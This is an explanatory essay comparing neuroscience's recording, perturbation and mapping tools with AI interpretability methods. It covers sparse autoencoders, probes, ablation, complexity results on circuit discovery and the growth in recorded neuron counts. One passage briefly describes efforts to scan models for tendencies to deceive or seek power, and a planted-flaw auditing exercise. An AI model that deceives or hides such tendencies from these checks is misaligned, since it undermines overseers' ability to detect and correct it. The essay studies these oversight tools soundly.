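# Neuroscience's recording and perturbation tools as a precedent for AI interpretability

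## What is compared, and what compounding means

Interpretability research explains what a trained neural network does by examining its internal activity and weights. Neuroscience has attempted something similar with brains for much longer. Since the middle of the twentieth century, neuroscientists have built instruments to record brain activity, disturb it and map the brain's wiring. Interpretability researchers often cite that history, some as encouragement and some as a warning. Which reading is right depends largely on whether each generation of instruments let scientists do more with what the previous generation had produced, or only replaced the earlier instruments.

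### Brains and the tools for studying them

A neuron is a brain cell that signals with spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond. Neurons pass signals to each other across contact points called synapses, and whether a neuron spikes depends largely on the signals it receives. Tools can record this activity, perturb it by exciting or silencing cells, or map the connections between cells. Recording shows how activity correlates with behaviour, but establishing cause requires perturbation. A map shows which cells could influence which others, but not when they do.

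No instrument does all three well. Sejnowski, Churchland and Movshon (2014) charted the available methods by spatial scale, from synapse to whole brain, and by timescale, from less than a millisecond to months. They also sketched the methods available in 1988, with large gaps where no useful method existed. They wrote that even in 2014, labs used most techniques one at a time. One lab would record spikes from neurons without knowing their type or connections, while another would reconstruct the wiring of the same circuit without recording its activity.

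The main tools, with rough figures, are these:

| Tool | Early landmark | Scale | Speed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single electrode | 1950s | One neuron or a few | Under a millisecond | The neuron's type and connections |
| fMRI | Early 1990s | Whole brain, in blocks a few millimetres wide | Seconds | Individual neurons and spikes |
| Connectome | 1986 (roundworm) | Every neuron in a small nervous system, or part of a larger one | None: a still map | Activity |
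| Calcium indicator | 2001 (the GCaMP family) | Up to thousands of neurons | Milliseconds at best, often much slower | Exact spike times; deep tissue |
| Optogenetics | 2005 | Chosen cell types or regions | Milliseconds | Records nothing by itself |
| High-density recording probe | 2017 (Neuropixels) | Tens to hundreds of neurons per device | Under a millisecond | Tissue away from the shaft |

An electrode is a fine conductor that picks up voltage changes near a cell. *The Development and Analysis of Integrated Neuroscience Data* (Glaser and Kording, 2016) points out that with one electrode, researchers could ask only how individual neurons respond to stimuli and relate to behaviour. Arrays of electrodes and optical recording let them ask how neurons interact. A high-density recording probe has thousands of contacts on one silicon shaft, but its electronics read only some of them at a time.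 In the monkey experiments in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, researchers read 384 of 4,416 contacts and recorded between 54 and 203 neurons per session. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* reports a newer design with 1,536 channels.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity and divides the scanned volume into small blocks called voxels. It needs no surgery, so it suits human volunteers, but it is slow because blood responds slowly. *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* describes such imaging methods as orders of magnitude slower than changes in behaviour. Calcium indicators fall between fMRI and electrodes in speed. They are proteins, made by the neuron, that glow more brightly when calcium enters the cell during spiking. A microscope can then follow many neurons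 at once, but the glow trails the spike because calcium takes time to bind to the protein. *A Modified Miniscope System for Simultaneous Electrophysiology and Calcium Imaging in vivo* contrasts this delay with the submillisecond resolution of electrodes.

Optogenetics is a perturbation tool. Researchers typically use a virus to carry the gene for a light-sensitive protein into neurons, and light then switches those neurons on or off. *The Hidden Brain* gives the examples of channelrhodopsin-2, which excites cells, and halorhodopsin, which silences them.

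A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and the connections between them. To make one, researchers image very thin layers of tissue with an electron microscope and trace each cell from layer to layer. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed, with 166,700 neurons, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a 2026 release from UKRI, Britain's public research funder.

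### Artificial networks and their nearest counterparts

An artificial neural network consists of simple arithmetic elements called units, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a result, its activation. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by gradually adjusting them to improve the network's outputs. In a large language model, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Successive layers add information from the surrounding text to these vectors, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

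Activations correspond to recorded brain activity, and weights to a connectome. Anyone who has the model's files can read both completely, which no neuroscientist can do with a mammal's brain.

Units look like the obvious counterpart of neurons, and early interpretability researchers studied them one by one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) links that habit to the "neuron doctrine", the view that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. This approach ran into trouble in both fields because many neurons and many units respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers now look more often for features, which are directions or patterns in a network's activations that they take to stand for one concept each.

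The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. It converts an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero, then reconstructs *h* as *Dz*, where each column of *D* is one feature's direction. The standard version is trained to minimise ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea partly to neuroscience, where researchers in the 1990s broke natural images into sparse components and found that these resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex.

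The laboratory practice closest to dictionary learning is probably spike sorting, in which software separates the mixed signal on an electrode into spikes from different cells. But each correctly sorted spike comes from a physical cell, which another instrument could in principle locate, whereas the evidence for a feature is indirect. The dictionary reconstructs the activations well, people can see a theme in what activates the feature, and changing the feature changes the output.

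A probing classifier is a simple model trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Keller and Eisenmann regard the linear kind as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which researchers train a classifier on fMRI voxels to identify, for example, the category of picture a person is viewing. Both methods can detect information that the system doesn't use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. A classifier may also succeed because of its own flexibility. As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues describe retraining it on random labels and subtracting the resulting accuracy from the original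 accuracy.

Two further tools intervene in the network's activity. One is ablation, which removes or overwrites a component's activity to see what changes. Researchers run the network normally, run it again with the component's activations replaced (by zero, by an average, or by values from an altered input), and compare a score of the output between the two runs. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits the AI pioneer Allen Newell with bringing the term into the study of technical systems. Ablation in a network is closer to acute inactivation, the temporary silencing of brain tissue, than to a lesion, which is permanent damage, even though in medicine the word means destroying tissue. The weights stay the same and the component is back on the next run, so the network doesn't reorganise as a brain can in the weeks after a lesion.

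Steering adds activity instead of removing it. The researcher picks a direction *v* and changes the activation from *h* to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. The closest match in neuroscience is optogenetic excitation, followed by the older method of electrical stimulation. If the model refuses more requests after steering, for example, the direction has some causal influence on refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that steering along one direction may change several features at once, so successful steering does not explain how refusal works.

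### Compounding and churn

Compounding means that later work uses earlier tools, data or findings and does measurably more with them. The three tests for it are measured gain, reuse and survival.

Measured gain requires better performance on a measure that stays the same from one tool to the next. Engineers who test successive calcium indicators on the same cells, with the same stimulation, can say how much better the new one is. When each tool has its own measure, improvement becomes a matter of opinion, and Barez and colleagues describe much of interpretability in roughly this way. Researchers score sparse autoencoders on reconstruction and sparsity, and steering vectors on how far behaviour shifts, even though people use both to steer models. A fixed measure can also be a poor one. The number of neurons that scientists record at once has grown for decades, but they can record more neurons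 without understanding them any better.

Reuse means that a later tool or study takes an earlier output as an input, which is more than citing it. The female fly connectome clearly meets this test. Software traced the cells in microscope images, scientists and trained proofreaders corrected the tracing from 2019 onwards, and separate groups supplied automatic labels for synapses and neurotransmitters. Companion papers then classified the proofread neurons. Glaser and Kording describe another case, in which researchers recorded neurons with calcium imaging and then examined them with electron microscopy to relate activity to anatomy.

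It is harder to say how common such combinations are. Glaser and Kording searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for neuroscience articles on electrophysiology (electrical recording), anatomy and genetics. They calculated the ratio of how often two of these subjects appeared together to how often they would by chance. Over 30 years, that ratio doubled for electrophysiology with anatomy and quadrupled for genetics with either. This is weak evidence of reuse, because a paper can combine two approaches without using the results of one in the other. Glaser and Kording also warn that a second kind of data may add little if the first already contains the same information.

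To survive, a finding must hold when researchers check it with a different tool, because a result that appears with only one tool may be a product of that tool. Whether a finding holds depends heavily on how the claim is worded. Hu and colleagues cite work in which independently trained sparse autoencoders produced different individual features, but the broader subspaces those features occupied were reproducible. Those results would have supported a claim about the subspace but not one about a single feature. Retraining the same tool is a milder test than switching to another, so a finding that fails after retraining is unlikely to hold with a different tool.

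Churn means failing these tests: new methods replace old ones without building on what the old ones found. No fixed measure connects the methods, nobody uses old outputs in new work, and findings disappear along with the tools that produced them. Mixed verdicts are likely, because a tool may show a large measured gain while the findings made with it do not survive.

Scientists can discard a method without withdrawing the findings it produced. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats, work that led to the discovery of cells tuned to lines at particular angles. A lab studying a large population of neurons would no longer record with one electrode at a time, but the discovery stands. A finding is withdrawn when scientists stop accepting it, whether because it was formally retracted or because nobody could reproduce it. This can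 happen while the method stays in use, as fMRI did after audits exposed false positives in common analyses. The replacement of methods is therefore poor evidence that a field is failing to accumulate knowledge, unless the findings are withdrawn too.

Some cases fall between these. Hu and colleagues recount how neuroscientists first explained how the brain represents objects by pointing to cells that respond to faces, then to patterns across many cells, and later to how those patterns change over time. The cells still respond to faces, but scientists changed their minds about how much that response explains.

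### What the evidence can show

Evidence on neuroscience's record comes in eight kinds, and they support different sorts of conclusion.

- Arguments, including the reasons for and against the comparison itself, can establish what would have to be true for the precedent to apply. Whether those things are true is a matter for the other kinds.
- Long-run counts show that a capacity grew, and how fast. They leave open what anyone learned from it.
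- Engineering records compare successive versions of a tool on one test. They are the cleanest evidence of measured gain, though only for the property under test.
- Audits check a method against material where the answer is known. In a null control, researchers run the method on material known to contain no effect and count how often it reports one anyway. The resulting error rate applies to the method, and it does not identify which published findings are wrong.
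- Large replications repeat a kind of study with far more subjects or in many labs. They bear directly on whether findings hold up, but a failure may come from small original samples, a weak method or an effect that never existed, and telling these apart takes further work.
- Perturbation experiments can establish that a component matters to a behaviour. As Hu and colleagues stress, several accounts of what the component does may predict the same change.
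- Tests on fully mapped systems let researchers compare a method's answer with a structure they already know. Such systems are small, so success may not carry over to larger ones. Failure is harder to excuse.
- Institutional case histories follow particular projects, funding programmes and data standards. They show how decisions played out and are the weakest guide to what caused what.

All of this evidence comes from the history of one field. If neuroscience's tools compounded, the cause may have been the tools themselves, decades of public funding, or the fact that brains stay much the same while scientists study them. There is no second neuroscience in which to change one of these and hold the others fixed. Treating each tool as a separate case helps somewhat, since a pattern that recurs in both fMRI and calcium imaging is less likely to be a coincidence. But the tools were developed among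 overlapping universities, journals, funders and statistical habits, so they are far from independent. The precedent can suggest specific ways interpretability could go wrong and specific checks that have caught errors before, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely interpretability is to succeed.

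## Arguments for and against the precedent

### New tools as the source of progress

Optimism about interpretability often rests on the idea that better instruments lead to better science. John Bickle (2016) defends that idea for neuroscience in *Revolutions in Neuroscience*. He argues that the field's revolutions over the past 60 years came exclusively from new experimental tools. This contradicts Thomas Kuhn's account, in which a science has a revolution when anomalies accumulate against one theoretical framework and scientists move to a rival. Bickle's two cases are mammals with engineered genetic mutations, and optogenetics together with DREADDs (receptors that scientists put into cells and control with a matching drug). He describes such tools in terms of their motivating problem (the need that led scientists to build them) and their hook experiments (the early demonstrations that persuade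 other labs to adopt them).

Part of interpretability's history fits this account well. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that researchers found single units in vision models that responded to cars or wheels. In language models, most units responded to a mix of concepts, which blocked progress until Anthropic and others applied sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing. Anthropic then found more than 30 million features in its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. In Bickle's terms, the mixed units were the motivating problem. A good candidate for the hook experiment is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified a single feature.

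Amodei calls the goal an "MRI for AI". Developers would scan a model for tendencies to deceive or seek power, adjust its training and scan it again, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after prescribing a drug. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this goal within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

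The medical comparison assumes that the tools have already been checked extensively. Doctors can trust a scan of a tumour because surgeons and pathologists have compared many such scans with the tissue itself. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison by planting flaws, but a flaw that arises on its own during training may look quite different inside the model.

Scholars also disagree about what new tools change. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, a 2018 reply to Bickle, accepts that optogenetics revolutionised experiments but questions whether it changed any concepts. One of its examples is the subfornical organ, a small brain structure. Scientists had linked it to drinking by 1970, and the link was in textbooks by the early 1990s, yet press releases presented a later optogenetic study as the discovery of the brain's drinking circuit. The study added that the structure contains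 excitatory and inhibitory populations with opposite effects on drinking. The reply calls this a step forward within an existing concept. That may count against a revolution, but it is a fair example of compounding, since researchers used a new tool to make an old finding more precise.

### Why artificial networks may be easier to study

If neuroscience has been slow mainly because brains are hard to access, interpretability could progress faster even without cleverer methods. Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six reasons to expect this. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew most of his examples from vision models, and some of his reasons apply to large language models better than others.

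*Every unit can be recorded.* Researchers can measure, without noise, how all the units in a network respond to millions of inputs, and can return to the same units later. This still holds for anyone who has a language model's files, although storing the recordings becomes a problem. A model with 100 layers, each outputting a vector of 10,000 numbers, produces a million numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, recording a billion tokens would take two petabytes.

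*The weights are known.* Olah points out that a connectome leaves out how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another. In vision models, he could sometimes read an algorithm directly off the weights. A language model's owner has its weights too, but they are harder to read as a wiring diagram because most language models use attention, which computes for each input how much information each token should take from the others. The routes that information takes therefore depend on the text as well as the weights.

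*Many units are copies.* The vision models Olah studied apply the same small detector at every position in an image. According to Olah, the early layers of one of these models, InceptionV1, have about 1,000 distinct units, compared with roughly 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. People can study 1,000 units one at a time. Language models also reuse weights at every token position, but they still have far too many distinct parts to study that way. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and Anthropic uses AI to label the features it finds.

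*Researchers can optimise the input.* A unit that responds to photographs of dogs may be detecting a whole head, an ear, or something that tends to appear alongside dogs. To distinguish between these, Olah starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the unit's activation. Whatever appears in the final image should be there because it raised the activation. Text is harder to optimise because words cannot be changed by small amounts. Even for images, Hu and colleagues cite evidence that these visualisations can look compelling but have little to do with the computation they are supposed to explain.

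*Interventions are easy.* By 2021 researchers had removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating units, and had stopped a game-playing agent from detecting one enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Another group rewrote a large part of a vision model by hand and put it back into the model. Ablation and steering are just as easy in a language model if the researcher has the weights.

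*Everyone can study the same model.* If a neuroscience lab reports an interesting neuron, another lab can't examine that neuron in its own animals, and the first lab will soon lose access to it too. Olah and his colleagues all had identical copies of InceptionV1 and could identify its car detector by number. For language models, such shared access depends on whether the developer publishes the weights. Anthropic has not published those of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outside scientists cannot check its 30 million features.

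A company's own researchers can therefore still record a model's activity, read its weights and intervene on it, and they all study the same model. The other two advantages apply mostly to vision models. An outsider who can only send text to a closed model and read its replies has none of the six advantages.

### Access without understanding

Nearly all the advantages Olah lists make it easier to get data or run experiments. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist, warned in *Science* in 2017 against expecting insight to follow from data and experiments. He wrote that neuroscience's technology and data were growing ever faster while its concepts and theory advanced slowly, and he doubted that industrial-scale data collection would close the gap. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) note in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* that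 artificial networks are still known as black boxes even though scientists have full access to their components.

Neuroscientists have explained some circuits part by part. In *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), the Harvard biologist Bence Ölveczky describes tracing signals through the retina, and from one specialised region to the next in the brains of singing zebra finches. In both cases a complex computation turned out to be a sequence of simple operations, and the properties of the neurons and their connections could explain each one. He then moved on to the cortex, where this approach has not worked for many complex behaviours. Nobody knows whether a large language model is more like the retina or the cortex in this respect.

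*Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, makes the more worrying argument that the tools can mislead in both fields. It starts from the difference between predicting and explaining. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, but it can also cause headaches. An algorithm might learn to use those headaches to predict whether a patient's Parkinson's symptoms have eased. The prediction would fail if patients took a painkiller, because their headaches would stop while their Parkinson's symptoms remained relieved. The link between dopamine and relief would still hold, and that kind of stability under intervention is part of what makes an explanation causal.

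Researchers who simplify a network can make the same mistake. Standard neuroscience techniques compress the activity of many cells into a few dimensions. When machine-learning researchers do this to an artificial network, the compressed version may match the network's behaviour on the training data but fail on a different kind of data. Interventions can also mislead researchers. In localisation illusions, for example, an experiment ties a function to the wrong part of a network. *Trading places* also notes that neuroscience's tools had already failed on modestly complex computing circuitry, apparently a reference to a well-known test on a simulated microprocessor. These results don't favour neuroscience over interpretability. The essay criticises neuroscientists for paying less attention to them than machine-learning researchers have, and for continuing to use the tools because they lack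 better ones.

### How many experiments it takes to find a circuit

*Trading places* also cites "complexity barriers", mathematical results on how the work of finding a circuit grows with the size of the network. Ramaswamy (2019) proved one for brains in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*. He assumes nearly ideal experimental conditions: a single animal in a fixed state, its complete connectome, and the ability to record, excite or silence any set of its neurons. The outcome of each experiment is whether the animal performed the behaviour. The task is to find the smallest set of neurons sufficient for the behaviour, meaning that the animal still performs it when every other neuron is silent.

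Ramaswamy proved that, unless P = NP, no general method can always do this without a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Roughly, P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ.

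Ramaswamy shows how to turn any instance of a problem already known to be among the hardest in NP into a neural circuit whose smallest sufficient set gives the solution to the original problem. A fast method for finding such sets would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Counting the possible circuits would not be enough to prove this, even though a set of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A road map can also contain exponentially many routes between two towns, and navigation software still finds the shortest one quickly. P ≠ NP excludes only methods whose running time grows like a fixed power of *n*. Concluding that the running time must grow exponentially requires a stronger assumption, such as the exponential time hypothesis, which many computer scientists also accept.

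His theorem concerns abstract biological networks, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, say that it cannot inform the search for circuits in artificial ones. They supply their own proofs for multi-layer perceptrons, plain layered networks that also form part of most language models. In one version of the problem, finding a circuit within a given size limit that produces the same output as the whole network on one input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. The problem doesn't get easier when the network is shallow, and accepting a circuit close to the smallest doesn't help under any of the five kinds of approximation they tried.

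These worst-case results show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but they leave open whether those include the networks people actually train. Training might produce structure that makes circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. The researchers also show that the single-input problem can be translated into satisfiability, an NP-complete problem that existing software often handles well in practice.

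Researchers can more easily find a sufficient set in which they know at least one neuron to be indispensable, if they accept that the set may also contain unnecessary neurons. They can do this by repeated halving, because the behaviour occurs when every neuron is active and doesn't when every neuron is silent. They put the neurons in any order and silence the first half. If the behaviour persists, they silence more of the list next time, and if it doesn't, they silence less. Each experiment halves the part of the list where the behaviour must disappear, until a single neuron makes the difference. Ramaswamy calculates that this search would need only about 40 experiments in a brain of 100 billion neurons.

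Adolfi and colleagues found a fast algorithm for the equivalent problem in artificial networks. They suspect that a popular method of automated circuit discovery, which tests components one by one and removes those that barely affect the output, is solving this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits it finds often include unnecessary components and stop matching the model on new inputs.

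So *Trading places* overstates these barriers when it calls them "insurmountable". The theorems rule out a method that is guaranteed to answer some strict questions quickly in every case. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) similarly finds that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can always find the smallest set of interventions that would give a circuit a desired behaviour, but that the task is possible for some standard systems. Discoveries don't require such guarantees, and Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex didn't depend on finding the smallest set of neurons sufficient for sight. The results do matter for anyone who hopes to certify that a model contains no dangerous circuit, because that requires a guarantee.

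### Lessons about inference

The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine in *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". If he is right, findings about brains may tell us little about artificial networks. The lesson Hu and colleagues offer could still apply, because it concerns how researchers reason about these systems. Neuroscientists have repeatedly drawn stronger conclusions than their data allowed, and then worked out which experiment was missing. Hu and colleagues turn that experience into five principles, plus a preliminary one about measurement.

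The first step is to ask how much a result depends on how researchers obtained it. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, can give different results depending on how the researcher altered the input and scored the output. A sensible first check for some methods is to run them on a network with random weights.

Researchers should treat their choice of what to study (a unit, a feature, a circuit or a whole population) as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could read task information from a population of neurons even after excluding the cells that were individually selective for it. Studying only the selective cells would have missed the information in the rest of the population. The evidence from artificial networks is mixed. In some, a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task, while in others, changing an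 interpretable unit changes the network's output.

Two further principles are that decodable information may go unused, as in the work on object categories, and that a component may matter to a behaviour without performing the operation researchers attribute to it. In zebra finches, silencing one song region immediately disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. Language models can also partly compensate for ablation. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what operation they think a component performs and predict which downstream quantities should and should not change.

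The fourth principle concerns how the components depend on one another, and the best example is an experiment on mice. While the mice waited to make a movement, neurons in a motor-planning area on both sides of the brain showed activity that predicted it. Each side might have sustained this activity alone, the two might have held redundant copies, or each might have needed the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either side could therefore maintain the plan, and the connection between them let the intact side restore the other. Silencing only one side would have shown that the plan was robust, but not that recovery depended on the other side.

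Finally, researchers should look for what stays the same when the details vary. Studies of language models have found circuits whose overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent over training and across model sizes, while the components carrying it out changed. If that is common, it is better to report the algorithm than the list of components.

This use of the precedent is more modest than Amodei's and more convincing, since the same gaps in reasoning do appear in both fields. It is less clear how much the principles will help. Hu and colleagues chose their cases with hindsight, and they don't compare studies that followed the principles with studies that ignored them. Neuroscientists have known most of these distinctions for years and still struggle to explain the cortex. Applying the principles also requires the right tools. The mouse experiment depended on silencing tissue briefly and letting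 it recover within a few seconds, which lesions can't do, so it arguably supports Bickle's position too.

### Where argument runs out

Bickle and Frégnac could agree on all the facts of neuroscience's history and still disagree about what that history shows. Bickle's view would gain support if findings made with one tool held up when tested with the next, and Frégnac's would if instruments kept improving over a long period but produced few lasting explanations.

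Olah's case depends on whether poor access is what held neuroscience back. If so, the usual methods should do much better on small systems that scientists have completely mapped and can disturb at will. The complexity theorems don't establish how quickly the computation needed to find a useful circuit in a trained network grows with the network's size, and more proofs of the same kind won't either. The test of Hu and colleagues' principles would be whether studies that follow them have to withdraw fewer findings.

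## Counting recorded neurons over time

Neuroscientists have records going back to the 1950s of how many neurons they could record at once, so this count is an obvious place to look for measurable progress. It depends on software as well as hardware, because an electrode only measures voltage and researchers use software to work out which neurons produced it.

### From voltage to neurons

When a neuron spikes, it briefly changes the voltage in the fluid around it. In extracellular recording, an electrode outside the cell detects this change, which fades with distance. If the electrode has a fine tip very close to one neuron, that neuron's spikes look much larger than its neighbours' and are easy to pick out. Otherwise, a recording site detects several neurons at once, and where sites are packed closely together, each neuron also appears on several sites.

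Spike sorting separates the neurons again. It works because any one neuron's spikes look much the same each time. In *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a physics review, the voltage at electrode *n* is

*v*ₙ(*t*) = Σₐ Σᵢ *T*ₙₐ(*t* − *t*ₐᵢ) + *η*ₙ(*t*)

where *a* labels the neurons, *t*ₐᵢ is the time of neuron *a*'s *i*-th spike and *η*ₙ is noise. *T*ₙₐ is a template, the voltage trace that one spike from neuron *a* leaves on electrode *n*. The software starts with only the voltages. It finds large deflections, groups those with similar shapes and takes the centre of each group as a first template. It then searches the recording for further spikes that match the templates, and repeats the process. Neurons can't spike twice within about a millisecond, so if a group contains spikes closer together than that, the software has made a mistake.

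Other mistakes are harder to catch. *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes* (Steinmetz, Koch and colleagues, 2018) said that no sorting algorithm was truly automatic and that people still had to correct the results by hand. The best check is to place a second electrode beside a cell and record its spikes independently, but this is so difficult that the datasets are small. Researchers can also copy real spikes from one part of a recording, add them to another part at known times and see whether the software finds them. This resembles planting a flaw in a language model and has a similar weakness, because the added spikes may lack the surrounding activity that made the originals hard to sort. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* still described the sorting problem as not fully solved in 2024, so any count of recorded neurons is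 partly an estimate.

### From single wires to Neuropixels

The metal electrodes of the 1950s typically recorded one neuron at a time. In the 1980s, scientists began twisting fine wires into bundles, such as the four-wire tetrode. A spike has a slightly different size and shape on each wire, so researchers can tell apart up to about 20 neurons. But each additional recording site needs another wire, and thicker bundles damage more tissue.

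Engineers got around this by using methods from the semiconductor industry to print many recording sites and their connecting lines on a thin silicon shank. Shanks had 16 or more sites by the 1990s and later up to 200. The cables then became the problem, since each site needed its own connection to an amplifier outside the brain. Engineers solved this by putting electronics on the device itself, so that signals from many sites could share a cable.

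Neuropixels 1.0, which appeared in 2017, combined these advances. It has 960 sites on a shank 70 micrometres wide and 20 thick, reads 384 of them at a time and records hundreds of neurons. Early wire electrodes were mostly handmade, according to *Recent Advances in Intracortical Neural Interfaces for Freely Moving Animals*, but factories make Neuropixels 1.0 with the same technology as computer chips, so it is cheap to produce in volume. The Simons Foundation (2021), a research funder, put the price at about $1,400.

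Neuropixels 2.0 has 1,280 sites on one shank or 5,120 on four, but it reads only 384 at a time, the same number as the original Neuropixels. The channel count therefore doesn't reflect its improvements. The device is about a third of the size, so mice can carry it more easily, and scientists can use it to follow the same neurons for weeks.

Following a neuron is difficult because the brain moves along the probe. The neuron's spikes then shift from one recording site to another and can seem to disappear. In *Neuropixels 2.0*, Steinmetz, Aydin and colleagues (2021) describe software that estimates and corrects for this movement. They tested it by moving the probe up and down by known amounts during three recordings. The correction raised the number of neurons with stable firing rates from 156 to 181 in one recording, from 103 to 201 in another and from 22 to 108 in the third.

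To test tracking over longer periods, the team showed mice the same 112 natural images on different days. Each neuron in the visual cortex responds to such a set in its own way, so the team checked whether a neuron's responses on the second day were more like its own earlier responses than those of its nearest neighbour. Because a wrongly matched neuron would pass about half the time by luck, they estimated the share correctly tracked as 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the share that passed. This gave 93% for recordings up to 16 days apart and 85% for those three to nine weeks apart.

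These figures come from only three mice and cover only neurons with clean, well-separated signals. In one mouse, the researchers lost almost all the tracked neurons at once, possibly because the device had shifted sideways. The implants themselves can last longer, and one was still recording well 309 days after surgery.

Each generation reused a lot from earlier ones. Neuropixels 2.0 uses the same cable, data card and recording software as 1.0, and one computer can run both at once. The motion correction is part of Kilosort, an existing sorting program, and it also improves recordings from the older device, though by less. Many of the same labs worked on both versions. Six labs tested the new one in 21 rats and mice, and 20 implants succeeded.

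Models predict that neurons' electrical fields contain details finer than the 15-micrometre spacing of recording sites on Neuropixels 2.0, so the Neuropixels team expected denser devices to perform even better. Neuropixels Ultra is denser, with sites about 6 micrometres apart. Another version, Neuropixels Opto, adds light for optogenetics.

### How fast the count has grown

Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording published the best-known estimate of this growth in 2011. According to *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, they collected 56 studies spanning about five decades and plotted the number of neurons recorded at once. The points fell roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the number grew exponentially, doubling about every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4.

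If *N*₀ is the number of neurons in year *t*₀ and *T* is the doubling time, the number in year *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^((*t* − *t*₀)/*T*)

If the number of recorded neurons doubles every 7.4 years, it rises about fourfold in 15 years (2^(15/7.4)). With a doubling time of 3.6 years, one of the later estimates, it rises about eighteenfold. For comparison, *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (Kording, 2011) put the doubling time for computer speed at two years, which would mean a rise of about 180 times over the same period.

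Stevenson still keeps a public list of electrode recordings, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) added newer electrode recordings and a separate set of optical ones. A post on the neuroscience blog xcorr then fitted several curves to the paper's data and reported Stevenson's updated estimate.

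| Estimate | Recordings | Doubling time | Rise over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 56 studies | 7.4 years | 4 times |
| Stevenson's update | Electrodes | 6 years | 6 times |
| Stevenson's second attempt | Electrodes | 4.5 to 5.6 years | 6 to 10 times |
| xcorr, constant growth | Electrodes | 4.5 years | 10 times |
| xcorr, accelerating growth | Electrodes | 3.6 years at present | 18 times |
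| xcorr, optical | Imaging | Just under 2 years | More than 180 times |

The choice of curve explains much of the spread in estimated doubling times. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the neuron counts, which gives a recording of four neurons in 1970 as much influence as a recording of a thousand in 2020. The constant-growth fit on xcorr used Poisson regression, which gives large counts more weight and so mostly reflects recent years. If growth has sped up, this method will produce a shorter doubling time from the same data. The accelerating model lets the doubling time change over the years. Its margin of error is ±0.1 years, but that holds only if the model is right, and the differences between models are much larger.

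Including optical recordings makes an even bigger difference. Imaging has improved faster than electrodes, which xcorr attributes to demand for sensors in phones and telecommunications. The optical estimate is also the least reliable, because the fit had trouble converging and the blogger had to set one parameter by hand.

It isn't clear whether electrode recording has accelerated, and a few decades of scattered records may not be enough to tell. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* describes growth over the past decade as continuing at essentially the old pace, based on a plot adapted from Urai and colleagues.

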